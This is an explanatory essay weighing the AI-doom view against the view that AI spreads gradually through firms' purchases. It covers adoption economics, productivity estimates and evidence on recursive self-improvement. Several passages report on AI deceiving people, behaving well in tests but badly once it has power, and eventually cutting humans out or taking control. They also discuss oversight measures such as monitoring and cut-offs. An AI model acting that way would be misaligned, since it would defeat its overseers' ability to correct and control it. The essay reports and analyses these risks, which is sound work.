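# AI Doom or Ordinary Capitalism: Can Economic Forces Predict What AI Does to Society?

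## The two positions and the claims inside them

Artificial intelligence (AI) now writes, programs and does some research well enough that people argue about what it will do to whole societies. Much of the argument is between two positions. The doomer view is that advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, perhaps suddenly. (Critics often use the word "doomer", but it is the shortest name for the position and need not be an insult.) The boring-capitalism view is that AI will spread mainly because firms buy it where it is cheaper than labour, and that its effects will be large but gradual, like those of earlier machines.

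The boring-capitalism view holds that firms' purchases drive the change. A separate claim, which seems to follow from it, is that somebody who understands what firms want and what they pay should be able to work out roughly where AI takes society. The two researchers most closely associated with the idea of ordinary AI reject this second claim.

### People who expect catastrophe

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares, states the doomer view most bluntly. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's one firm prediction is that if people build superhuman AI, they will by default lose control of it.

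Part of the reason is how AI systems are trained. Developers adjust a modern system until it behaves well rather than writing out its goals line by line, so the goals it ends up with may differ slightly from the ones they intended. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares compared this to human appetite. A taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat healthily, but once technology improved and people invented fast food, the small gap between what humans wanted and what was good for them became a large one. He expects the helpfulness of present AI systems to carry over just as badly.

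Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish easy predictions from hard ones. Lincoln Quirk quotes two of their examples in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*: your lottery ticket will almost certainly lose tomorrow, though nobody knows which numbers will come up, and an ice cube in hot water will melt, though nobody can track its molecules. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it hard to predict when dangerous AI will be developed. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the book's website, they point out that the physicist Leo Szilard could warn the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first bomb was six years away.

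The route is also a hard call. The book tells a story of extinction, but *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, says the story is not a prediction. *Why did you pick this setup?*, also on the website, sketches other ways such a story could begin. A breakthrough in memory or learning might produce far more general systems. Progress might stall for years, and everyone might declare the bubble over, before researchers find a missing algorithm. Or there might be no breakthrough, and AI might slowly spread through the economy and run unsupervised for longer. People would patch the misbehaviour they noticed, and things would go mostly fine until the systems could cut humans out if they acted together. To anyone living through it, most of that last story would look exactly like the boring-capitalism view.

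*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, makes a stronger claim about timing. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement by both sides, says the *AI 2027* side expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade, possibly as far as superintelligence and nanofactories. The proposed mechanism is recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. Derek Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) describes it as a model building a better model, which then builds a better one. The *AI 2027* side expects progress to accelerate sharply around the time AI automates AI research, so "sudden" here means a very steep but continuous rise.

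The camp also disagrees about tactics. Scott Alexander, another *AI 2027* author, wrote on his blog Astral Codex Ten that incrementalists want a moderate tone that keeps academia, industry and government listening, while MIRI thinks the public is more likely to respond if the case is made without hedging.

### People who expect ordinary adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, class AI as a general-purpose technology in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Such a technology, like electricity, is used across most of the economy and needs many further inventions and reorganisations before it pays off. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a powerful tool that people can keep under control. They expect its economic effects to take decades, because developers must turn methods into products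 and organisations must then reorganise around them. They call this last step diffusion, the social process by which use of a technology spreads, as distinct from its invention or first sale. Narayanan gave the same estimate in a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk and insisted that he is not an AI sceptic.

In a separate argument about safety, Narayanan and Kapoor break the fear of losing control into three steps: AI becomes more capable, its capability turns into power over the world, and people can no longer take that power back. They accept that capability will probably keep growing. Doomers think nobody can stop a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so they focus on alignment, which means trying to make a system's aims match its developers' intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much less from alignment and want organisations to use audits, live monitoring, minimal access rights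 and automatic cut-offs to keep systems from gaining power. They also think the market will help, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth buying, and no firm would trust a system with large decisions after it had failed at small ones.

A system that behaves well in tests but badly once it has power would get past that filter. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that leading models have already shown some deception, but they treat it as an engineering problem. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree. They argue that hopeful stories about AI tend to assume it is either unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless, and Narayanan and Kapoor rely on something close to the second assumption. Narayanan and Kapoor also qualify their position. Their essay leaves out military AI, and in a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they grant that their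 whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement arrives.

The economist Robin Hanson predicts a slow timetable by extrapolating from the share of jobs that machines do more cost-effectively than people. On that measure, he thinks general AI could be a century away, with humans still better at some jobs in 2100. When an opponent proposed tracking the breadth and strength of AI's abilities instead, Hanson asked for a theory of why another measure should matter more. The two measures can diverge for a long time. For example, self-driving cars can improve enormously before many drivers lose work.

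Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology studies, makes the most modest claim of the group. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk he gave to historians that November, he called the adoption of generative AI so far totally normal, "boring even". He describes adoption as a social process of information and learning, in which hype gets people to experiment, early adopters show what a tool can do, and everyone else follows slowly once its usefulness is obvious. People eventually trust their own experience over the hype and stop using tools that don't work for them. Vinsel adds that the largest uncertainty around a new technology is usually how useful it is. This makes it harder to predict the future from present incentives, because what a firm will pay for AI depends on its usefulness.

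### Four claims that travel together

The boring-capitalism view bundles four claims, about pace, channel, safety and predictability.

The claim about pace is that AI's large effects will take decades. Mounk distinguished speed from scale in his interview with Narayanan, and the two are separate questions, because someone can expect a transformation that is slow but eventually enormous.

The claim about channel is that AI will affect society through commerce, mainly through labour substitution, which means using a machine for a task that a paid worker did before. Substitution applies to tasks rather than whole jobs. A truck driver also inspects the vehicle, secures the freight and deals with paperwork, so software that handles motorway driving replaces only part of the job. How far substitution goes depends a good deal on AI agents, which are systems that use tools to take a series of actions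 toward a goal. An agent might take over a whole chain of tasks, while a chatbot helps with one. AI can also affect society through other channels. Recursive self-improvement would happen largely inside AI laboratories, and a lonely person who talks to a chatbot in the evening is not using it in place of a paid worker.

The claim about safety is that no catastrophe will come, which still leaves room for other harms. Narayanan and Kapoor think normal AI could bring mass job losses in particular occupations, rising inequality, mass surveillance and a weaker free press, and they describe their concern as "simply about the current path of capitalism". They call such harms extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

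Predictability is the claim that someone who knows the incentives can say what will happen. Two concepts from social science, externalities and emergent effects, complicate this claim. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and isn't reflected in its price. American meatpackers and steamboat owners once cut corners on safety because workers and customers bore much of the cost, and regulation later shifted that cost back to the companies. An emergent effect, such as a traffic jam, is an outcome of many interacting people or systems that none of them intended and that nobody could predict by studying any one of them. A firm's incentives may explain why it bought an AI system without explaining either kind of consequence.

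People combine the four claims in different ways. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up whose stated purpose is "the full automation of the economy", hold the predictability claim in its strongest form. Their essay is titled *The future of AI is already written*, and Luke Drago attacks that claim in *Technocalvinism* (2025). One founder, Tamay Besiroglu, also said that the company wants a fully automated economy "as fast as possible", as the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge reports in *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job ‘as Fast as Possible’*.

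| | Pace | Channel | Safety | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | No date; slow and fast routes both possible | AI pursuing ends nobody chose, perhaps after ordinary commercial adoption | Catastrophe by default | Path unpredictable, end predictable |
| *AI 2027* authors | Radical change within a decade | Automated AI research | Control without alignment is not enough | Worth attempting through dated scenarios |
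| Hanson | Perhaps a century | Labour substitution | Current trends give little cause for alarm | Extrapolates long economic trends |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Decades | Products, adoption and institutional change | People can keep control; serious systemic harms remain | Social effects unpredictable |
| Mechanize's founders | As fast as possible, as an aim | Labour substitution, up to full automation | Full automation is worth hastening | Path and end both predictable |

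Narayanan and Kapoor, like the founders of Mechanize, expect AI to affect society through economic forces, but the two pairs disagree completely about whether the results are predictable. Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism, the claim that technology, or the incentives behind it, fixes the course of society whatever people choose. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident about the outcome, but their confidence comes from the difficulty of controlling superhuman AI and depends little on any theory of what firms will buy.

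Narayanan and Kapoor write in the guide that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, so a reader can coherently accept one and doubt the other. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the reply from the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, disputes both. It rejects two theses about pace (that advanced AI will diffuse slowly and that AI progress has strict speed limits) and four about danger and how to prepare for it. None of the six is about whether incentives predict social effects. The best-known exchange between the camps has mostly been about pace and danger, and has rather neglected that question.

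### What different kinds of evidence can test

Economic theory starts from assumptions about costs. Given AI's price and reliability, an economist can work out which tasks a firm would hand over and what would hold it back. This helps answer questions about channel and, with further assumptions, pace, but it can't predict how capable AI will become. Theories of emergent effects can show how individually sensible choices might add up to something nobody wanted, and one sound example refutes the claim that outcomes can always be predicted from incentives. These theories are much less useful for estimating how likely such an outcome is in the actual economy.

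The decades-long timetable is based mainly on history, and the strength of that evidence depends on how closely AI resembles earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor openly assume that AI is similar enough to follow the old patterns of diffusion unless specific evidence points the other way. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, that "nothing ever happens" is an excellent rule most of the time but fails at some of the most important moments. Collecting more cases will not settle this disagreement, because the two sides dispute whether any past case is comparable to AI.

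Data on adoption and employment measure pace and channel directly, but only up to the present. To measure diffusion, a researcher has to know how many people use a product, for how long and for what; the guide stresses that making it available to hundreds of millions of people is not enough. Test scores are a poor substitute for this information. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this reveals very little about its ability to practise law, since the exam rewards memorised knowledge. Adoption data also cannot establish safety, because ten years of slow, profitable adoption would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account and the gradual route to disaster that Yudkowsky and Soares describe equally well.

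Experiments and incidents can show that a behaviour is possible, but they are weaker evidence of how often it happens. For example, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, draws on news reports, so it over-represents failures that journalists find newsworthy.

People's past forecasts are evidence of how good their judgement is, but only on questions with clear answers, which tend to be narrow. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "human-machine intelligence parity" that is decided by exam performance in mathematics, physics and computer science. Probabilities of catastrophe have even less evidence behind them. An insurer can count past car accidents and a poker player can calculate from the rules, but a forecaster of AI catastrophe has no comparable set of past events and no precise model. The estimates vary, often by orders of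 magnitude.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that research could reduce the uncertainty. They compare catastrophic misalignment to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of striking Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. They call such a risk speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero and nobody yet knows. The AI Futures Project objects to setting a risk aside because it is speculative in this sense.

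A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Experiments on present models bear on the difficulty of alignment, though it is disputed how far their results carry over to much stronger systems. Nobody can directly test whether a takeover would succeed. Economists and historians have most to offer on the years before a superhuman system exists, when firms are still deciding what to buy and how to use it.

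## The economic argument for gradual change

The economic argument for gradual change starts with a firm deciding whether to give a task to an AI system. The numbers in the example below are invented, but economists use similar calculations to estimate how fast AI will spread and how much it will add to output.

### One firm and one task

Suppose an insurance office pays an employee $30 to process a claim by hand. An AI system can do it for $2, plus $10 for a person's time to check the result. Even after the check, 5% of the claims go out with an error the employee would not have made. The expected cost of a claim with the AI system is therefore $12 plus 5% of the cost of an error.

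If an error costs the office 200 dollars, the total is 22 dollars and the office saves 8 dollars on every claim. If an error costs 2,000 dollars, the total is 112 dollars and the office keeps doing the work by hand. The office breaks even when an error costs 360 dollars.

The price of the AI model barely matters here. In the 2,000-dollar case, a free model would only lower the cost from 112 dollars to 110. A more reliable model would change the decision, because at an error rate of 0.5% the total falls to 22 dollars. But to be 95% confident that the error rate is that low, the office would have to see about 600 claims in a row without a mistake, and it would have to start again if the supplier changed the model.

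Setting up the system also costs money. If the office spends 80,000 dollars on software, training and new procedures, and then saves 8 dollars a claim, it needs to process 10,000 claims to recover that cost. An insurer that handles 1,000 claims a day does so in two working weeks, but an office that handles ten a day needs about four years and may sensibly wait for a better system.

Firms differ in all of these numbers, so they adopt the same technology at different times. An improved model makes adoption worthwhile for only some of them, and thousands of yes-or-no decisions add up to a fairly smooth adoption curve. But the curve is smooth only because firms differ. If one new model were far more reliable at a great many tasks, a large number of firms could adopt it in the same year. Firms also leave externalities out of the calculation unless a court or regulator makes them pay.

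### Four stages and what slows them

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a four-stage process in which the office's decision is one step. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a product, and diffusion follows as others do the same. They argue that the speed of every stage is limited.

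Narayanan and Kapoor are least sure of the limit on the speed of invention. They suggest that invention may be slowed by the cost of computing power and by AI researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas, which led the field to neglect neural networks for decades. They also cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed more than a billion citations and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. But they think their argument would hold even if invention became arbitrarily fast, because AI does most of its good or harm once people deploy it.

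The economic argument for gradual change puts more weight on innovation. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving let companies collect more realistic data, which improved the driving further. This took more than two decades because safety limited how many cars a company could put on the road in each round. Office work has a milder version of the same problem. An agent that books the wrong flight costs its user money, so it can't learn by trial and error as freely as a chess program. Firms also keep a lot of their knowledge in employees' heads and may not want to share sensitive data, so developers may have to repeat the learning in each industry, or even each company.

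Adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individual people will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. The essay illustrates why caution makes sense with Epic's software for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which nobody knows yet when a prediction would be useful, so in terms of the insurance example, Epic had measured the wrong error rate.

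The limit on diffusion is the time that organisations need to reorganise, as factory owners had to before electric motors paid off.

The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most conservative users, when the most aggressive ones will determine the pace of change. A hospital that buys a sepsis predictor has to hold long meetings, make a large payment and train its staff, but a doctor can get a second opinion from a chatbot by opening a browser. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It argues that the 80,000-dollar set-up cost applies to an older kind of software, and that general AI fits into existing work much as a human assistant would.

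This reply is convincing for AI as an assistant but much less so for AI that replaces workers, because the doctor in the example still examines the patient, checks the chatbot's suggestion and takes the blame for a mistake. Millions of people can start using a chatbot for advice within a year or two even if very few organisations let it do a job unsupervised.

### Hanson's case for decades

Robin Hanson reaches a similar timetable in less detail in *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. (GPT here means general-purpose technology.) He recalls the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, when enthusiasts claimed that a new economy had overturned the old rules. Economists such as Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian answered that the old principles explained most of it, and Hanson thinks they were basically right. The internet eventually had big effects, but much later than the enthusiasts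 had said. Steam, electricity and personal computers were slow too, because firms had to reorganise and build complementary capital, the other equipment and systems that make a new technology useful.

Hanson also counts four cycles since 1900 in which enthusiasm for automation and American share prices rose together. The first three ended in about 1929, 1973 and 2000, and he expects the current one to end soon. He joined the 1980s boom as an AI researcher and now thinks he was gullible.

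Andrew McAfee accepts the history of general-purpose technologies but expects generative AI to be an exception, because it spreads over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language. Hanson replies that adding economic value takes much more than language and an internet connection, and that many firms have found it hard. The insurance office example supports his view, since nearly all of the office's costs come from checking, errors and set-up.

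Hanson says that noticeable effects on economic growth and on the share of people in work would change his mind. These are fair tests of whether AI has transformed the economy, but they give little warning, because the transformation is already under way by the time growth or employment changes. Hanson also says he no longer follows the technical details closely and doesn't need to. That is reasonable only if AI belongs in the same category as steam and personal computers, which his four cycles cannot establish.

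### From tasks to the whole economy

To estimate the total effect, an economist has to add up many decisions like the insurance office's. Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025, first circulated in 2024) does this with a version of Hulten's theorem. Under the theorem, as long as AI works by making individual tasks cheaper, the gain in total productivity equals the fraction of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving on them.

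Acemoglu estimated a productivity gain of about 0.7% over ten years. He took 19.9% of tasks as exposed to AI and assumed that only about 23% of these would be profitable to automate within the decade. He put the saving on those tasks at 27% of labour costs, an average from early studies of call-centre workers and writing tasks. Labour makes up about 57% of the cost of the tasks. Multiplying these figures gives 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57, or roughly 0.007.

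*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reuses the formula with newer data. In its experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, people with AI were 1.81 times as productive as people without it. Newer models also cut the time a task took by about 8% a year. If that continues for five years, to the middle of the decade, tasks will take 66% as long as they do with current AI, and people with AI will be about 2.75 times as productive as people without it, a gain of 175%. Multiplying that gain by the same 19.9% and 57% gives almost 20%.

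Better AI explains less of the jump from 0.7% to 20% than it seems to. The newer calculation leaves out the profitability filter, and that omission alone would raise Acemoglu's figure to 3.1%. It also uses a 175% productivity gain where the theorem requires a cost saving. A worker who does 2.75 times as much in an hour cuts the labour cost of each task by only 64%.

| Calculation | Exposed tasks | Share worth automating | Gain or saving per task | Labour's share of cost | Gain over ten years |
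|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 57% | 0.7% |
| Acemoglu without the profitability filter | 19.9% | 100% | 27% | 57% | 3.1% |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | 19.9% | 100% | 175% | 57% | 20% |
| The same gain, as a cost saving | 19.9% | 100% | 64% | 57% | 7% |
| The same saving, with Acemoglu's filter | 19.9% | 23% | 64% | 57% | 1.7% |

The estimate in the last row is probably too low, because a larger saving would make more tasks worth automating. Even so, the choice of filter changes the estimate by a factor of four, and nobody can observe in advance how many tasks firms will find it profitable to automate.

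Other economists have produced estimates between these extremes. Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026), a compilation from an investment firm, lists a gain of 1.5% by 2035 from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2–6% over ten to twenty years from Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, and 5–10% over ten to fifteen years from Martin Baily and colleagues. Economists reach the lower figures by assuming narrow use and slow diffusion, and the higher ones by assuming that AI spreads broadly, as information technology did in the late 1990s, or that it boosts innovation. These estimates are weak evidence for gradual change because the economists assumed much of the pace.

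The saving per task is better documented. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI usually raises productivity by 20–60% in controlled studies and by 15–30% in most workplace experiments. Acemoglu's 27% is near the top of the workplace range. But as *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) points out, his evidence on savings comes mostly from tasks that are relatively easy for AI, and complex tasks that depend on context will be harder.

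Bottlenecks are a further reason to expect modest total gains. If AI made 80% of the work in a job free and instant but left the other 20% unchanged, output per hour would rise fivefold and no further, however good the AI became. Economists connect this with Baumol's cost disease, in which activities that are hard to improve take up a growing share of total cost. Jones (2025), as summarised in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, applies the idea to research. Jones and Tonetti (2026) build it into a model in which AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas. Growth in their model is still slow when firms cannot easily substitute one kind of task for another, because human labour improves slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that once a machine can do a task cheaply, the task loses much of its value and people move to work that machines can't yet do.

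### AI as a worker or a founder

All of these estimates treat AI as something that firms buy, like a better machine. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks this is a mistake that comes from economists' habit of dividing production into labour (people) and capital (equipment). He has in mind a future AI that could do what ambitious adults do, such as learn a new trade, do research, operate robots remotely, or found and run a company. He acknowledges that no such system exists today. Economists would class it as capital because it runs on chips, but in most other respects it would behave like a growing population of workers.

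Byrnes builds his argument on two things economists already believe. The first is that there is no fixed amount of work, so a larger population does not leave people permanently idle. Newcomers buy things, start firms and find new things to do. The second is that manufactured goods tend to get cheaper as producers make more of them. This has never applied to human workers, since nobody can mass-produce them, but it would apply to AI workers. More AI workers would find more profitable things to do, which would raise demand for AI workers, and making more of them would make each one cheaper. Byrnes concludes that their price would never settle and their number would grow explosively. He points to humans as a precedent, since a slower version of the same process turned a few thousand of our ancestors into eight billion people.

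If he is right, another AI system could do the checking in the insurance example. A new insurer founded and staffed by AI would have no old procedures to replace, so it would avoid most of the $80,000. Slow incumbents would lose their customers instead of delaying the change. Byrnes also doubts that Hanson's indicators would show all this. When something becomes extremely cheap, it can count for little in economic statistics, so life could change radically while measured growth stayed moderate.

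Economists have a good answer to the claim about prices. A market can balance supply and demand every day while both keep growing, and growth theories routinely account for this. Economists have also studied the feedback. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) traces the economic literature on it to a 2017 paper by Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who worked out when automation by AI could produce accelerating or even explosive growth. Byrnes's criticism applies better to forecasts such as Acemoglu's. A ten-year estimate based on studies of existing chatbots assumes that nobody will invent a very different kind of AI in that time, and Byrnes reasonably wants economists to state that assumption at the start.

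Physical limits are a harder problem for Byrnes. AI workers need chips and electricity, and growth can only go as fast as the scarcest input allows. Byrnes replies that a profitable shortage gives people, or AI systems, a reason to design around it, and that human brains run on sugar, water and oxygen, so intelligence cannot require anything rare. Such shortages therefore need not be permanent, but he doesn't show how long the redesign would take, which is the point in dispute.

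Most of the remaining disagreement is about what AI will be able to do. Two economists can use the same theory and reach opposite conclusions if one expects better chatbots and the other expects AI that can found companies.

### Bottlenecks inside and outside the AI system

In a 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, co-written by Scott Alexander, the AI Futures Project expects AI to reach this level through recursive self-improvement within two to ten years. It considers adoption by AI laboratories, governments and armed forces far more important than the slow decisions of ordinary firms. Laboratories face little regulation, know the technology well and already use their newest models, so the usual obstacles to diffusion hardly apply to them. A laboratory that had produced superintelligence could use it to overcome the remaining obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red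 tape.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits on AI's power are outside the AI system, so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design.

The insurance example helps separate the limits each side has in mind. The model's price and error rate belong to the system, and self-improvement could reduce both. Better AI might also take over some of the checking. The $2,000 cost of an error depends on courts and customers, and better AI does not lower it. The time the office needs to become confident that the error rate has fallen is also outside the system. In other fields, the outside limits are much tighter. Drug trials require human subjects, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that societies will, or should, let AI developers quickly scale up experiments on people.

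The two sides disagree about whether some limits come from the outside world or from AI itself. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the two decades that self-driving cars needed to limits imposed by the outside world. The AI Futures Project notes that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. It argues that the long delay therefore came from how inefficiently current AI learns from data, which researchers or AI systems could improve. This is a strong argument about learning, but it does less to explain how quickly regulators and passengers would trust an AI driver that learned this efficiently, since teenagers get their licences under rules that society took a long time to settle.

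Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is also ambiguous. They write that the limits "are (and should be)" external, which is partly a prediction and partly a recommendation. Some limits can't be removed, such as the time a drug needs to act on the body, but people can repeal a safety rule or skip a check, and they might do so if they thought a competitor was about to.

### Whether the loop has started

*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves the term recursive self-improvement for an AI system that fully designs and develops its own successor, and says "We are not there yet". It also reports that Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Neither statement settles whether advances in AI are speeding up further advances. AI could greatly speed up its own development while people still take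 part in the work, and research progress may not have grown as much as code output.

Cunningham and colleagues set out a more precise test. They ask whether progress in AI would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing, and they call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires the product of three quantities to be greater than 1:

(return to research) × (extra research effort from more capable AI) × (extra capability from better algorithms) > 1

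The return to research compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power developers need to reach a given level of capability. Both have roughly tripled each year, which makes the return about 1. The estimate for the last quantity is 6.5, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. The remaining quantity, the gain in AI research productivity from each extra point on the index, must therefore exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or about 15%.

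Their rough estimate of the actual return is 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers any faster. In a more recent survey, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the true return even lower, and they conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

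That conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. The 9% return is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to be rising. The 15% threshold is also uncertain. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also list a 2026 estimate of a tenfold annual gain. With that estimate and everything else unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% return.

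Several things could still weaken the loop. If AI speeds up only one of two equally costly parts of model training, overall efficiency can at most double before the other part prevents further gains. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. Better algorithms may also need more computing power before they become useful, and adding computing power depends partly on whether data centres can be built. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

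Until recently, most of the direct evidence consisted of the companies' own judgements. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its Opus 4.6 model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff because most of the tests had become too easy for the model, according to *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* by METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI. In July Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its researchers and engineers and did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. In September the company published an index in which the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made those ratings, and people still supervised the work.

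METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The main result, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that the scores of Anthropic's models on a version of the capabilities index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that a faster build-up of training compute had not caused this. It also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress, although human researchers were still in charge.

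The result is close to a threshold Anthropic had set for itself, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August the company had said its models had not reached it. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If AI provides 80% of the extra pace, it makes research about 1.7 times as fast, a little short of doubling. But METR thinks the true overall speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and the upper part of that range is above the threshold. Anthropic also redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

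A doubled pace is strong evidence that AI now speeds up AI research at one leading company, but weaker evidence that the process can sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explains the difference using a number much like the reproduction number of an infectious disease. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to further improvements that compound over successive generations of models. Progress can be rapid while the number is still below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anybody notices an acceleration. Anthropic's computing power kept growing during the period METR studied, so the finding does not show what would happen if such inputs stopped growing.

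One detail suggests that the loop is getting stronger. Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If productivity really doubled, and the newer model scored fewer than five points higher on the index, the return would exceed the 15% threshold. But informal polls are poor evidence that productivity doubled, and a person's output can rise much faster than that of a whole research programme.

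Even a self-sustaining loop of AI improvement might not transform the wider economy at the same speed. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI systems improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. They think runaway improvement in narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term. It would show up most in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as software and mathematics, and much less in work with no clear right answer. METR's result is similarly limited to tasks that are easy to measure.

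The loop also needs money. Larger models need more chips, and laboratories pay for them mostly with outside investment because their revenue does not cover the cost. Slow adoption would therefore not cut off their funding at once. But investors are counting on future customers, and if firms adopt AI as slowly as Hanson predicts, the money for computing power could run short before the loop can continue without it.

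## Whether competition fixes the outcome

A firm that would rather keep its staff may still have to replace them once its rivals have done so and cut their prices. If competition leaves firms so little choice, the claim that economic forces can predict what AI does to society looks much stronger. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who founded Mechanize, apply this reasoning to whole civilisations in *The future of AI is already written* (2025), a bold statement of technological determinism.

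In their view, physical constraints and economic incentives have already roughly settled which technologies people will develop and in what order. They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. They think somebody will inevitably build AI agents that do whole jobs, and that the only choice left is whether to speed this up or wait for others to do it.

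### A fixed order of invention

Every invention depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on lens grinding. Once the earlier inventions exist, several people often find the next one at about the same time. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently worked out the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray took almost identical telephone designs to the patent office on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues add a recent case, inferring from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

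These cases are good evidence that individual inventors matter less than their biographers think. If Hall had died young, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. But Hall and Héroult had learned much the same chemistry and hoped to sell to much the same industries, so their case is weak evidence of what a different society would have invented. A list of simultaneous inventions also leaves out possible inventions that nobody made, because they left no patents to count.

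Barnett and colleagues compare societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated fields, cities laid out on grids, money, kings, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

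Drago uses the same example against them. The peoples of ancient Mexico and Central America put wheels on children's toys but had no carts. The Maya built a straight road more than sixty miles long but had no wheeled vehicles to use on it. Some historians attribute this to a lack of animals to pull carts. Drago answers that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs instead of using carts. Builders also lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years.

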